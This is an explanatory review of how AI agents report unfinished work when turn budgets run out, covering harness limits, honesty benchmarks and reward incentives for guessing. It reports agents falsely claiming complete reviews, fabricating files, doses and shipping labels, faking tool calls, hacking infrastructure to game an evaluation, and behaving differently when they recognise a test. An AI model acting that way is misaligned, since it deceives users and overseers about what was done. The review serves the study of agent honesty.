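# Training agents to admit failure instead of fabricating when their turn budget runs out

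## What happens when an agent runs out of turns?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as a web search or a command, and reading the result. Each round of acting and reading is a turn. Each turn takes time and money, so developers usually set a turn budget, which is a limit on the number of turns. If the budget runs out before the task is finished, the agent may say so and hand over what it has, or it may present a guess as a finished result or claim work it never did. The person who asked for the work often reads only the final message, where these false claims can look exactly like success.

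### The loop and its limits

The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, runs the searches and commands the model requests, feeds the results back, counts the turns and controls what happens at the limit. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as "the runtime that coordinates model calls and manages the run".

The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, includes an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it writes a closing message, and the loop ends because the message requests no tool. If a developer caps this run at two turns, it stops before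 the edit. Reporting success or failure takes a turn of its own, so a cap of three lets the model complete the repair but ends the run with an error code for reaching the maximum number of turns and no final response.

Harnesses can also limit things other than turns. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute, accepts limits on messages, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), turns, clock time, working time and cost. Limits are often paired. One Inspect example sets ten minutes of working time per task, with thirty minutes of clock time as a backstop. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave search agents 5, 10 or 20 tool calls, counting only successful ones, and also capped output tokens. Dahal and colleagues allowed 100 model calls for a reasoning problem and 1,200 for rebuilding a program from its compiled form. Spending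 limits are less exact, because a harness can calculate the price of a response only after it arrives. Docker's agent tool also has spending caps, and a sample message from Docker shows a run that has used $0.0312 of a permitted $0.0300.

### Episodes and rewards

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the end, and a trajectory is the record of that attempt. Li and colleagues write a trajectory as an alternating sequence of states and actions, where each state holds everything the agent has seen and done up to that point. Checking an agent's final message against what it did requires this record.

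Researchers in reinforcement learning distinguish two ways for an episode to end. Termination means that the task itself has ended. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for users of the reinforcement learning library Gymnasium, gives success, failure and a robot falling down as examples. Truncation means that a limit cut the episode off while the agent was still working. Gymnasium has an environment wrapper that sends a separate truncation signal once the episode passes a maximum number of steps (Farama Foundation, *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*). Reaching a time limit counts as termination if the limit is part of the task, like the clock in a timed exam, and the agent then has to be able to observe how much time remains. Versions of OpenAI's Gym before 0.26 sent a single "done" signal for both cases, and the Farama Foundation says that incorrect handling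 of time limits is a common problem. The distinction also affects what a model learns from an attempt that was cut short.

In reinforcement learning a model attempts many tasks, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour in the better-rewarded attempts more likely. An outcome-only reward depends solely on whether the final answer or end state passes a check, for example whether the answer matches a reference or the program passes its tests. A widely used training method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives an advantage:

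advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. If one attempt is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the other three get about −0.58 each, whether they ended in an invented answer or an admission of failure. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the correct attempt, from the first search to the last sentence, and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the other three. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

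### One question, eight actions

A user asks a search agent what year a small town opened its first public library. The harness allows eight actions, each a search or a page visit. By the eighth, the agent has read the town's website, which gives no date, and a newspaper item about the library's move to a new building in 1931. It has also found an index of the county archive, but the link to the library's file is dead. It still has not found the year. The episode can now end in at least five ways.

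| Ending | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Cut off with no answer | Nothing, or an error code from the harness |
| Unsupported guess stated as fact | "The library opened in 1912." |
| Guess labelled as a guess | "I did not find the year. My guess would be the 1910s." |
| Not found, with an account of the search | "Not found. I checked the town's website, a newspaper and the county archive's index. The archive's file on the library would not open." |
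| Partial result | "The library existed by 1931, when it moved to a new building. I did not find the year it opened." |

The last three are honest. A labelled guess may be of little use, but the reader can see how much weight to put on it. The partial result is honest because of its second sentence. Without that sentence, it would be an omission, which is a report that doesn't disclose a gap but doesn't explicitly deny it either. The cut-off is harder to classify because the agent has made no statement that could be honest or dishonest. Whether the user learns of the failure depends on what the harness passes on.

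"The library opened in 1912" is a fabrication because it states as a finding a year that appears nowhere in the trajectory. Adding "according to the county archive" would also make it an overclaim, since the agent's record shows that it never read the archive's file.

A wrong answer is not always a fabrication. Suppose one of the pages, a local history site, had given 1908 when the true year was 1909. An agent that answers 1908 and names the site is wrong, but it has reported what it found. Li and colleagues' agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so a faithful answer about who holds some office could be years out of date. Conversely, the invented 1912 might be correct by luck, and it would then pass a check against the reference answer. Because an answer key cannot identify fabrications, a person or another program has to compare the agent's message with its trajectory.

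Published failure counts do not always separate honest mistakes from false claims of success. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One of their five groups of failures, "done but wrong", covers episodes in which the agent declares the task done and the evaluator disagrees, so it can include both kinds.

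### What harnesses do at the limit

The harness partly determines which of the five endings the user gets. The simplest rule is to stop the agent at a limit. In the system of Seip and colleagues, the planning model can end an episode by calling done, fail or abstain. Otherwise the harness ends it after 50 interface actions, 70 planner turns, or six tool errors in a row. If the planner uses up its turns without making one of those calls, no final action is recorded and the episode scores 0. Successful episodes took a median of nine planner turns, so an agent on its seventieth is probably stuck. The system masks untrusted parts of the screen to defend against planted instructions, and in many of the episodes that ran out of planner turns, the agent could not work out which masked element it needed. Episodes that reached the limit of 50 interface actions contained few refused requests. Their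 tasks were simply long, such as collecting several invoices from a mailbox and forwarding them in one e-mail. An agent that is lost and one that needs a little more time can therefore both fail at a limit, although a user would want a different report in each case.

The standard harness in the same experiments comes from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-using agents, and offers only DONE or FAIL. An agent can use FAIL to admit failure honestly, but not to describe what it tried. The evaluators check the final state of the machine, so on most tasks an agent that declares failure scores no better than one that the harness cuts off.

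Toolkits for deployed agents mostly report the stop to the developer's program. Anthropic's includes a field for the final text only when a run succeeds. A run that hits a limit returns an error code, its cost and a session number, which the developer can use to resume the session with its full history. The work is therefore saved, even though nobody has described it to the user. Docker records "budget_exceeded" as the reason a run ended, which distinguishes a stopped run from a completed one, and its message includes the limit reached.

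In OpenAI's toolkit, a run that exceeds its turn limit normally raises an exception, but OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that the developer can supply a function that returns a fixed text instead. The sample text is "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." This admission is very reliable because the harness counts the turns and the model plays no part. But because the developer wrote the text before the run began, it contains almost no information about the run. The user with the library question would receive it with no mention of 1931 or the archive.

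A second kind of rule tells the agent to finish. Dahal and colleagues built a baseline called the Direct Control Agent, which sends subtasks to other model calls ("workers") and picks its next step after reading what they return. The harness posts a budget update each time another tenth of the allowance is used. When nine tenths are gone, it sends a message headed "FINISH NOW", telling the agent to submit its best answer so far on that turn. If the agent does not comply, the system submits the latest worker's output, regardless of what it contains. The submission tool has a single field, described as only for a complete final solution, and no option for declaring that there is none.

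The agent could write its doubts into that field, but they would not affect its score. On the reasoning tasks, the grader extracts the answer and ignores the text around it, and on the programming tasks, the score comes from tests on the submitted files. The more elaborate agent that Dahal and colleagues propose cannot write its own closing message at the limit, because it ends a run by naming an output already in memory. Its workers, however, must rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and those on the programming tasks must also list what remains to be done, including anything broken or unverified. The controlling model uses these reports to plan its next steps, but they do not count toward the final score.

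Li and colleagues go further and force an answer. Their search agent explores several lines of inquiry as branches of a tree, and the same model, acting as a critic, estimates how close each branch is to an answer. If no branch has produced an answer when the tool calls run out or the remaining share of tokens falls below a threshold, the harness stops the search, selects the unfinished branch with the highest estimate, and instructs the model to write a final answer using only the evidence gathered there. This mechanism, which they call the budget backstop, is meant to guarantee a valid output. With the library question, the harness would probably select the branch with the newspaper item and require an answer from it. Restricting the model to gathered evidence gives some protection against pure invention, but that evidence does not contain the year. The model could still reply that the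 sources do not settle the question, but nothing in the mechanism treats that reply as a proper result.

The same paper contains a proof that, given a large enough budget, the search reaches an answer with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof assumes that there is a path on which every step gains a minimum amount of information, and an agent that has run out of leads is not on such a path. It also guarantees only that the search reaches a state the critic rates highly enough to answer from, and the critic can be mistaken.

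There are decent reasons to force an answer. An agent at its limit may have enough evidence and simply not have written the answer down, or it may have a correct candidate among its earlier attempts. On a benchmark where every question has an answer, a blank scores zero, so a forced answer can only help the average. Li and colleagues scored their agents this way, by exact match and word overlap with reference answers. But a run that would have been truncated then ends with a submitted answer, as an ordinary run does, and unless the harness marks it, readers cannot tell that the answer was forced.

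Part of this would be easy to fix. A harness could offer a second closing tool alongside "finish", with fields for what the agent did and what is missing, and reserve extra turns for filling them in. But agents may not use such a tool. The planner of Seip and colleagues could call fail or abstain at any point, yet in some episodes it used up all its turns without calling either.

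## How often do agents misreport unfinished work?

Most measurements of misreporting come from agents that still had turns left. In some experiments the agent skipped part of a job it could have finished, and in others a broken tool or a missing file made the job impossible. In both cases, researchers could compare the agent's final message with its trajectory. The misreporting rates range from zero to nearly every attempt, depending on the model, the task and what the rate counts. The three benchmarks that supply most of these numbers didn't vary the turn limit, so they don't give a rate for agents that have just run out of turns.

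### Reviews with unread files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five tasks that each involve reviewing a large set of files. Three tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's infrastructure settings (100 files), and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The two text tasks are vetting 240 files of mathematical proofs and turning a software team's 519 planning documents into a brief for its next few weeks of work. The prompts ask the agent to report how it scoped its review, which gives an agent that read only half the files a clear place to disclose that.

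The tools work and the tasks are feasible. Each task's files fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model in the study. The largest set, the proofs, is about 381,000 tokens and fills 76% of the smallest window. No other set fills more than 27% of it. The agents also ended every run themselves, so neither the size of the context window nor a turn limit can explain why they left files unread.

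To measure coverage, Smyth and colleagues listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the result of a tool call. Seeing the file's name in a directory listing was not enough. This standard is generous because an agent that sees one distinctive line of a 300-line file gets credit for the whole file.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It classified each incomplete review as an admission of the gap, an omission, or an overclaim (a false claim of a full reading). Smyth and colleagues call omissions and overclaims misleading.

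Twelve models each attempted every task twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. The agent claimed a full review in 52.8% of those 774 runs and didn't mention the untouched files in another 27.5%, so 80.4% of the reports were misleading.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admissions | Omissions | Overclaims | Misleading share |
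|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
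| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |

Models with similar totals can mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed a full review but usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete, while Claude Fable 5 almost always either claimed a full review or admitted that its review was incomplete. Within the Claude and GPT families, the researchers found no sign that more capable models were more honest about incomplete reviews.

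Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Some false claims are surely honest mistakes by agents that read nearly everything and lost track of a few files, but that doesn't explain the claims from agents that had read so little.

The false claims also hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the tasks, between one and four in each, such as a backup job that reports success when it fails. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. This is a correlation, and the two groups had different mixes of models and tasks.

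Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more of the defects (76.8%), partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. An admission is therefore not evidence of better work, but it is useful because the user then knows the review needs finishing.

The benchmark probably misses some false claims, because an agent that touches every file can say it read them all in full without receiving the overclaim label. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the distinctive lines. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model only the proof file with the defect. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line.

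The 80.4% rate applies to incomplete reviews of large, tedious file sets, not to agent work in general. The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler file sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### When the agent delegates the reading

An agent can often hand part of a job to subagents, which are other model runs that report back to it. This should help with a long review. Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents in 1,200 additional runs with six Claude and GPT models.

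| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Overclaims, as a share of incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were left incomplete. A user would therefore be better off with the subagents, even though the last row makes delegation look bad for honesty. But the reviews that stayed incomplete very rarely came with a warning. Explicit false claims became less common among them, while more of them failed to mention the unfinished work at all.

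It is also less clear what the lead agent knew. The coverage measure pools everything that the lead agent and its subagents read, so a lead agent that trusts a subagent's false claim can overclaim without having seen any evidence against it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, the document that reports its tests of the model, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A similar problem could arise at a turn limit if an agent must write its closing report from subagents' summaries with no turns left to check them.

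### Tasks that the agent cannot finish

An agent that has run out of turns can no longer complete its task, unlike one that skipped some reading. Experiments with broken tools come closer to this situation. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 200 tasks in which something ordinary goes wrong and tested eleven models on them. They took the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide failures from their superiors.

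Their definition compares the same two things as OverclaimBench, the report and the trajectory. Let g be the user's goal, R the final report and τ the trajectory. The function Φ equals 1 if what it is given indicates success and 0 if it indicates failure. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

An agent counts as misreporting unfinished work only if its report indicates success and its trajectory indicates failure. The definition doesn't require evidence that the agent meant to deceive. A judge model, GPT-5, checked the agent's response for specific things, such as whether it mentioned that a file would not open. GPT-5 was also one of the eleven models under test. An agent that guessed or made up a stand-in file counted as honest if it said so.

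| What goes wrong | What counts as deception | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading files are broken | No report of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file opens but lacks the needed information | No report of the gap | 76.4% | 55.0% to 90.0% |
| The file will not open, but one with a similar name will | Answering from the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90.0% |
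| The agent has no tool for downloading a file | No report of the failure | 72.0% | 30.0% to 97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | No report of the failure | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

In many cases the trajectory shows that the agent had the relevant information. One agent was looking for a dose of the drug Xarelto, and its log contained the line "Dose found: None", but it gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This closely resembles the library's invented opening date, except that a broken tool stopped the search instead of a limit of eight actions.

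Some agents went further and created the file they had failed to download. They saved invented medical records or policy reports under the requested name, then analysed them as if they were real. This happened in an average of 22.3% of runs when the download tool was missing and 45.0% when the file did not exist. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus had the highest rate, at 70% for nonexistent files. GPT-5 also often wrote a stand-in file, but it consistently stated that the contents were synthetic.

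GPT-5 reported the problem every time the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception. But the same model failed to report a broken reading tool in 62.5% of runs, so a model can apparently learn to report one kind of failure and not another. Smyth and colleagues later tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that training work, and found that 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were misleading.

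The wording of the request greatly affected how often agents misreported their work. Many of the tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list or a Python dictionary. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the most deceptive models and separately added an instruction not to guess or simulate and to report problems promptly.

| Model | Deception with a strict format | Without the strict format | Deception without an honesty instruction | With the instruction |
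|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-k2 | 95.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% |

A format that accepts only an answer gives agents no obvious place to admit failure, and Dahal and colleagues' submission tool shares this weakness. But many agents in the experiment hid the failure even when the format allowed them to report it.

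The honesty instruction, a few lines of text, cut the rate of deceptive runs by 33 to 48 percentage points, so Guo and colleagues seem too pessimistic in calling its effect limited. But between a quarter and half of the runs with the instruction were still deceptive, which is far too many for a user who sees only the final message.

Other changes had less effect. When the researchers removed the follow-up task and asked only for the download, agents reported the failure somewhat more often but fabricated files just as often or slightly more. Removing hints about the file's contents made little difference.

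### The same models on other tasks

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found much lower rates with newer models and a different kind of task. Their agents work in simulated applications for e-mail, shopping, payments and music. The benchmark has 477 variants of 257 ordinary tasks. Each variant adds some pressure that could lead the agent to misreport, such as a message invoking a manager's authority, a notice threatening the agent's future use, a corrupt file, or a service that limits the number of queries. Each variant has a control version without the pressure.

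A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reads the whole trajectory and votes three times. It counts a report as deceptive only if the report materially misleads the user, and it must cite evidence. Leaving out a problem counts only if the agent knew about it when writing the report. An honestly reported failure does not count.

| Model | Runs with a clear verdict | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0% |
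| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 24.8% |

These rates are for the variants with pressure, so on their own they don't show how much the pressure contributed. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge reached no clear verdict in more than a tenth of runs.

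Most of the deceptive reports contained explicit falsehoods. In one task, agents had to forward an e-mail with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the label's filename, e-mailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The agent that forged the label scored higher for task completion.

Claude Opus 5 made no deceptive reports in AgentDecept, yet in OverclaimBench it falsely claimed a full review in 36 of 100 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive in 15.0% of its AgentDecept runs and misleading in 56 of its 100 file reviews. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter standard, particularly for omissions, which accounts for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that a failed request or an exhausted quota usually produces an error message that the agent can see, while an unread file produces none.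 If this is right, an agent may be more honest about a turn limit when the harness sends a message about it.

The rates developers report also depend on the test. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's system card for those models, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5 still falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 OverclaimBench runs. The drop in Anthropic's test may well be real, but it did not carry over to long file reviews.

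Newer models are not necessarily more honest in every respect, either. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models because it more often makes knowingly false statements when instructed to. This is a different failure from falsely claiming success without being told to.

A low rate in testing is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal states suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*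 (2026) in September, OpenAI makes the related point that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

There is less evidence from ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in GPT-5.6's coding traffic. They also cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 real coding-agent sessions, in which 22.58% of misalignment episodes were inaccurate self-reports. That percentage leaves out sessions where nothing went wrong, so it can't be converted into a rate per session.

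All these comparisons assume that the trajectory is accurate. This is normally safe because the harness keeps the record, but there has been at least one serious exception. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, investigated and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues.

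### Reports near a limit

The quotas in AgentDecept are the closest thing to a budget in these benchmarks. They limit how often the agent can query a service but leave it free to make changes and write its report. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its queries and deleted nothing, but told the user it had deleted all the eligible threads. Such cases were not especially common, however. DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models worked for a long time under quotas, perhaps because they kept retrying, and produced relatively few deceptive reports.

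Across all the pressures, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between longer trajectories and more deception. This counts against the idea that agents become less honest the longer they work. It has less bearing on turn limits, because the agents had up to 60 turns and used an average of 16, so most stopped well before the limit.

The timing of pressure may matter more than the length of the run. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had been deceptive after an authority notice at the start, and reran them with the notice delayed. With the notice at turn 2, the model was deceptive in 12 of 23 runs. Some drop was to be expected because the researchers had picked tasks on which the model had already been deceptive. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no steady decline, so it would be risky to conclude that a late warning from the harness does less harm than an early one.

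In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes working on difficult projects whose results were hard to check, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He reports that the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what was missing. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects that training rewards this, but doesn't think the models are consciously plotting to deceive anyone.

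One person's impression was that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its context window filled up, and that Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, tended to do so at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. When he gave the models a budget, they stopped earlier than they needed to and cited the budget or, sometimes, time constraints that did not exist. Several newer models have since replaced both, and he expected the problem to shrink considerably within a year. His impressions are still valuable because they concern agents running short of a resource, which the benchmarks hardly cover.

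Harder tasks may make misreporting more common. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), as summarised by Smyth and colleagues, describes more cheating on the hardest tasks, along with cases in which agents fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. Agents probably also run out of turns more often on hard tasks. If so, false reports could be more common among runs that reach the limit than among all runs, even if the limit itself has no effect on honesty.

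Separating these two effects would require running the same agent on the same tasks with different turn limits and checking its final messages against its trajectories. Li and colleagues varied the number of tool calls but did not make that check.

Greenblatt's experience also suggests that how a harness asks for the final report affects whether the agent admits to unfinished work. When he asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not, so a harness could reserve a turn for that question. He also tried letting the agent exit only after it wrote a sentence confirming that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist, but the agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false.

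## Why does scoring only the final answer reward guessing?

An outcome-only reward gives an agent nothing for either admitting failure or answering wrongly. Guessing is always the better choice because the guess might be right. This is easy to show for questions with a short answer. Explaining why an agent would claim work it never did also requires showing that a grader might accept the claim.

### When a guess pays

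Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, answering scores p on average and abstaining scores 0. Answering therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a thousand.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns 0. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L

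which is greater than zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. If a wrong answer loses 1 point (L = 1), the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points (L = 3), the threshold rises to 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering under the first penalty (0.6 − 0.4) and loses 0.6 under the second (0.6 − 1.2).

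Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Both methods help only if the model can judge its own chances of being right. A model that is 90% confident but right half the time will keep answering under either method.

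### The last turn

While an agent has turns left, an outcome-only reward favours more searching, because another search can raise p. On the last turn, the agent can no longer search, so it can only guess or admit that it doesn't know.

The agent looking for the library's opening year is in this position after its eighth action. It has found that the library existed by 1931. Suppose a guess of 1912 has a 3% chance of being right. Under an outcome-only reward, that guess is worth 0.03 on average, and "not found" is worth 0. If a wrong answer scored −1, the same guess would be worth −0.94.

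GRPO turns this small difference into a training signal that sometimes favors guessing over admitting failure and never does the reverse. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and never finds the year. It admits failure in four and guesses in the other four, and one guess happens to be right. The lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven attempts get about −0.38 each. The four guesses therefore average +0.38, while the admissions average −0.38. If every guess is wrong, the group has no effect on training. If another attempt finds the year, the wrong guesses and the admissions get the same negative advantage.

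*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when a model has a search tool, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

This gives the agent an incentive to answer, but not yet to deceive. If the grader extracts only the year, "My best guess is 1912" earns as much as "The library opened in 1912", so the reward neither encourages nor discourages labelling a guess as a guess.

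### When the grader reads a report

Many agent tasks have no short answer to check, so a person or another model grades the agent's report. Here an agent can gain from concealing a failure. Let q be the probability that a false claim of completion passes, in which case it earns 1. Let c be the cost if the grader catches it, and h the reward for an honest failure report. The false claim earns q − (1 − q)c on average, which beats the honest report when

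q > (h + c) / (1 + c)

With h = 0.2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. Lying then has a higher expected reward than admitting failure unless the grader catches at least 40% of false claims.

| Reward for an honest failure report (h) | Cost of a caught false claim (c) | A false claim pays when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.8 |

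When h is 0, this is Chow's rule with q in place of p. An agent with no turns left can't improve p, the chance that its answer is right, but it can still raise q, the chance that its claim passes the grader, by writing a longer and more confident report. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that language-model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A grader that never sees the trajectory is even less able to catch a false claim, since it can hardly tell whether an agent read all hundred files. This would fit Greenblatt's suspicion that training rewards apparent success.

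Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, uses an economic model of an agent and the person it works for to describe the extreme case. The agent receives a bonus for each success it claims. If nobody verifies the outcome, any positive bonus makes "success" the agent's best report, regardless of what happened. Raising the bonus therefore doesn't make the agent more honest, and Su concludes that the bonus must depend on verified outcomes.

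Su also offers a bound on how much false reporting can survive verification, but it does not hold for agents that usually fail. Under this bound, if several independent checks can each catch a false claim, the share of claimed successes that are false should not exceed the probability that every check misses. Two checks that each catch half would keep it to 25%. Now suppose an agent finishes 20 of 100 tasks and claims success on all of them, and a caught claim earns nothing. Those two checks catch 60 of the 80 false claims, which leaves 40 accepted claims, half of them false. Runs that reach a turn limit are mostly failures, so checks that look adequate across all runs could be much too weak for these.

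This part of Su's work is theory and simulation. In the simulation, combining verification with other incentives cut the share of false success claims from 33.3% to 11.5%. But Su programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives, so the result doesn't show whether trained language models would respond the same way.

### Pretraining and leaderboards

Kalai and colleagues trace confident false answers to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They prove that pretraining produces errors even if the text contains none.

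The proof uses the language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, and invalid otherwise. The rate at which the model generates false statements must be at least about twice this classifier's error rate. The result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models.

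Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest to tell from false statements. For these, the rate of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. The year a small town opened its library is much more like an obscure birthday, so a model may tend to produce a plausible year before any reward has taught it to guess.

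Later training could correct this by teaching the model to say "I don't know", and some of it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to measure progress discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but may score it below a fair answer with invented details. SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software, gives "I don't know" the same score as a broken repair. A model that guesses when unsure therefore ranks higher on nearly all of these tests than an otherwise identical model that abstains. Developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models, so they end up selecting for guessing.

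This last step is plausible, but it is an argument about how developers behave. Neither paper trains the same model under different scoring rules and compares the results.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating the penalty for a mistake in each question, which they call an "open rubric". The model would read an instruction such as "Answer only if you are > t confident", along with the penalty, t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, as in Chow's rule. They tested part of the idea with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

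| Model | Instruction about scoring | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Errors cost nothing, so guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Errors cost nothing, so guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

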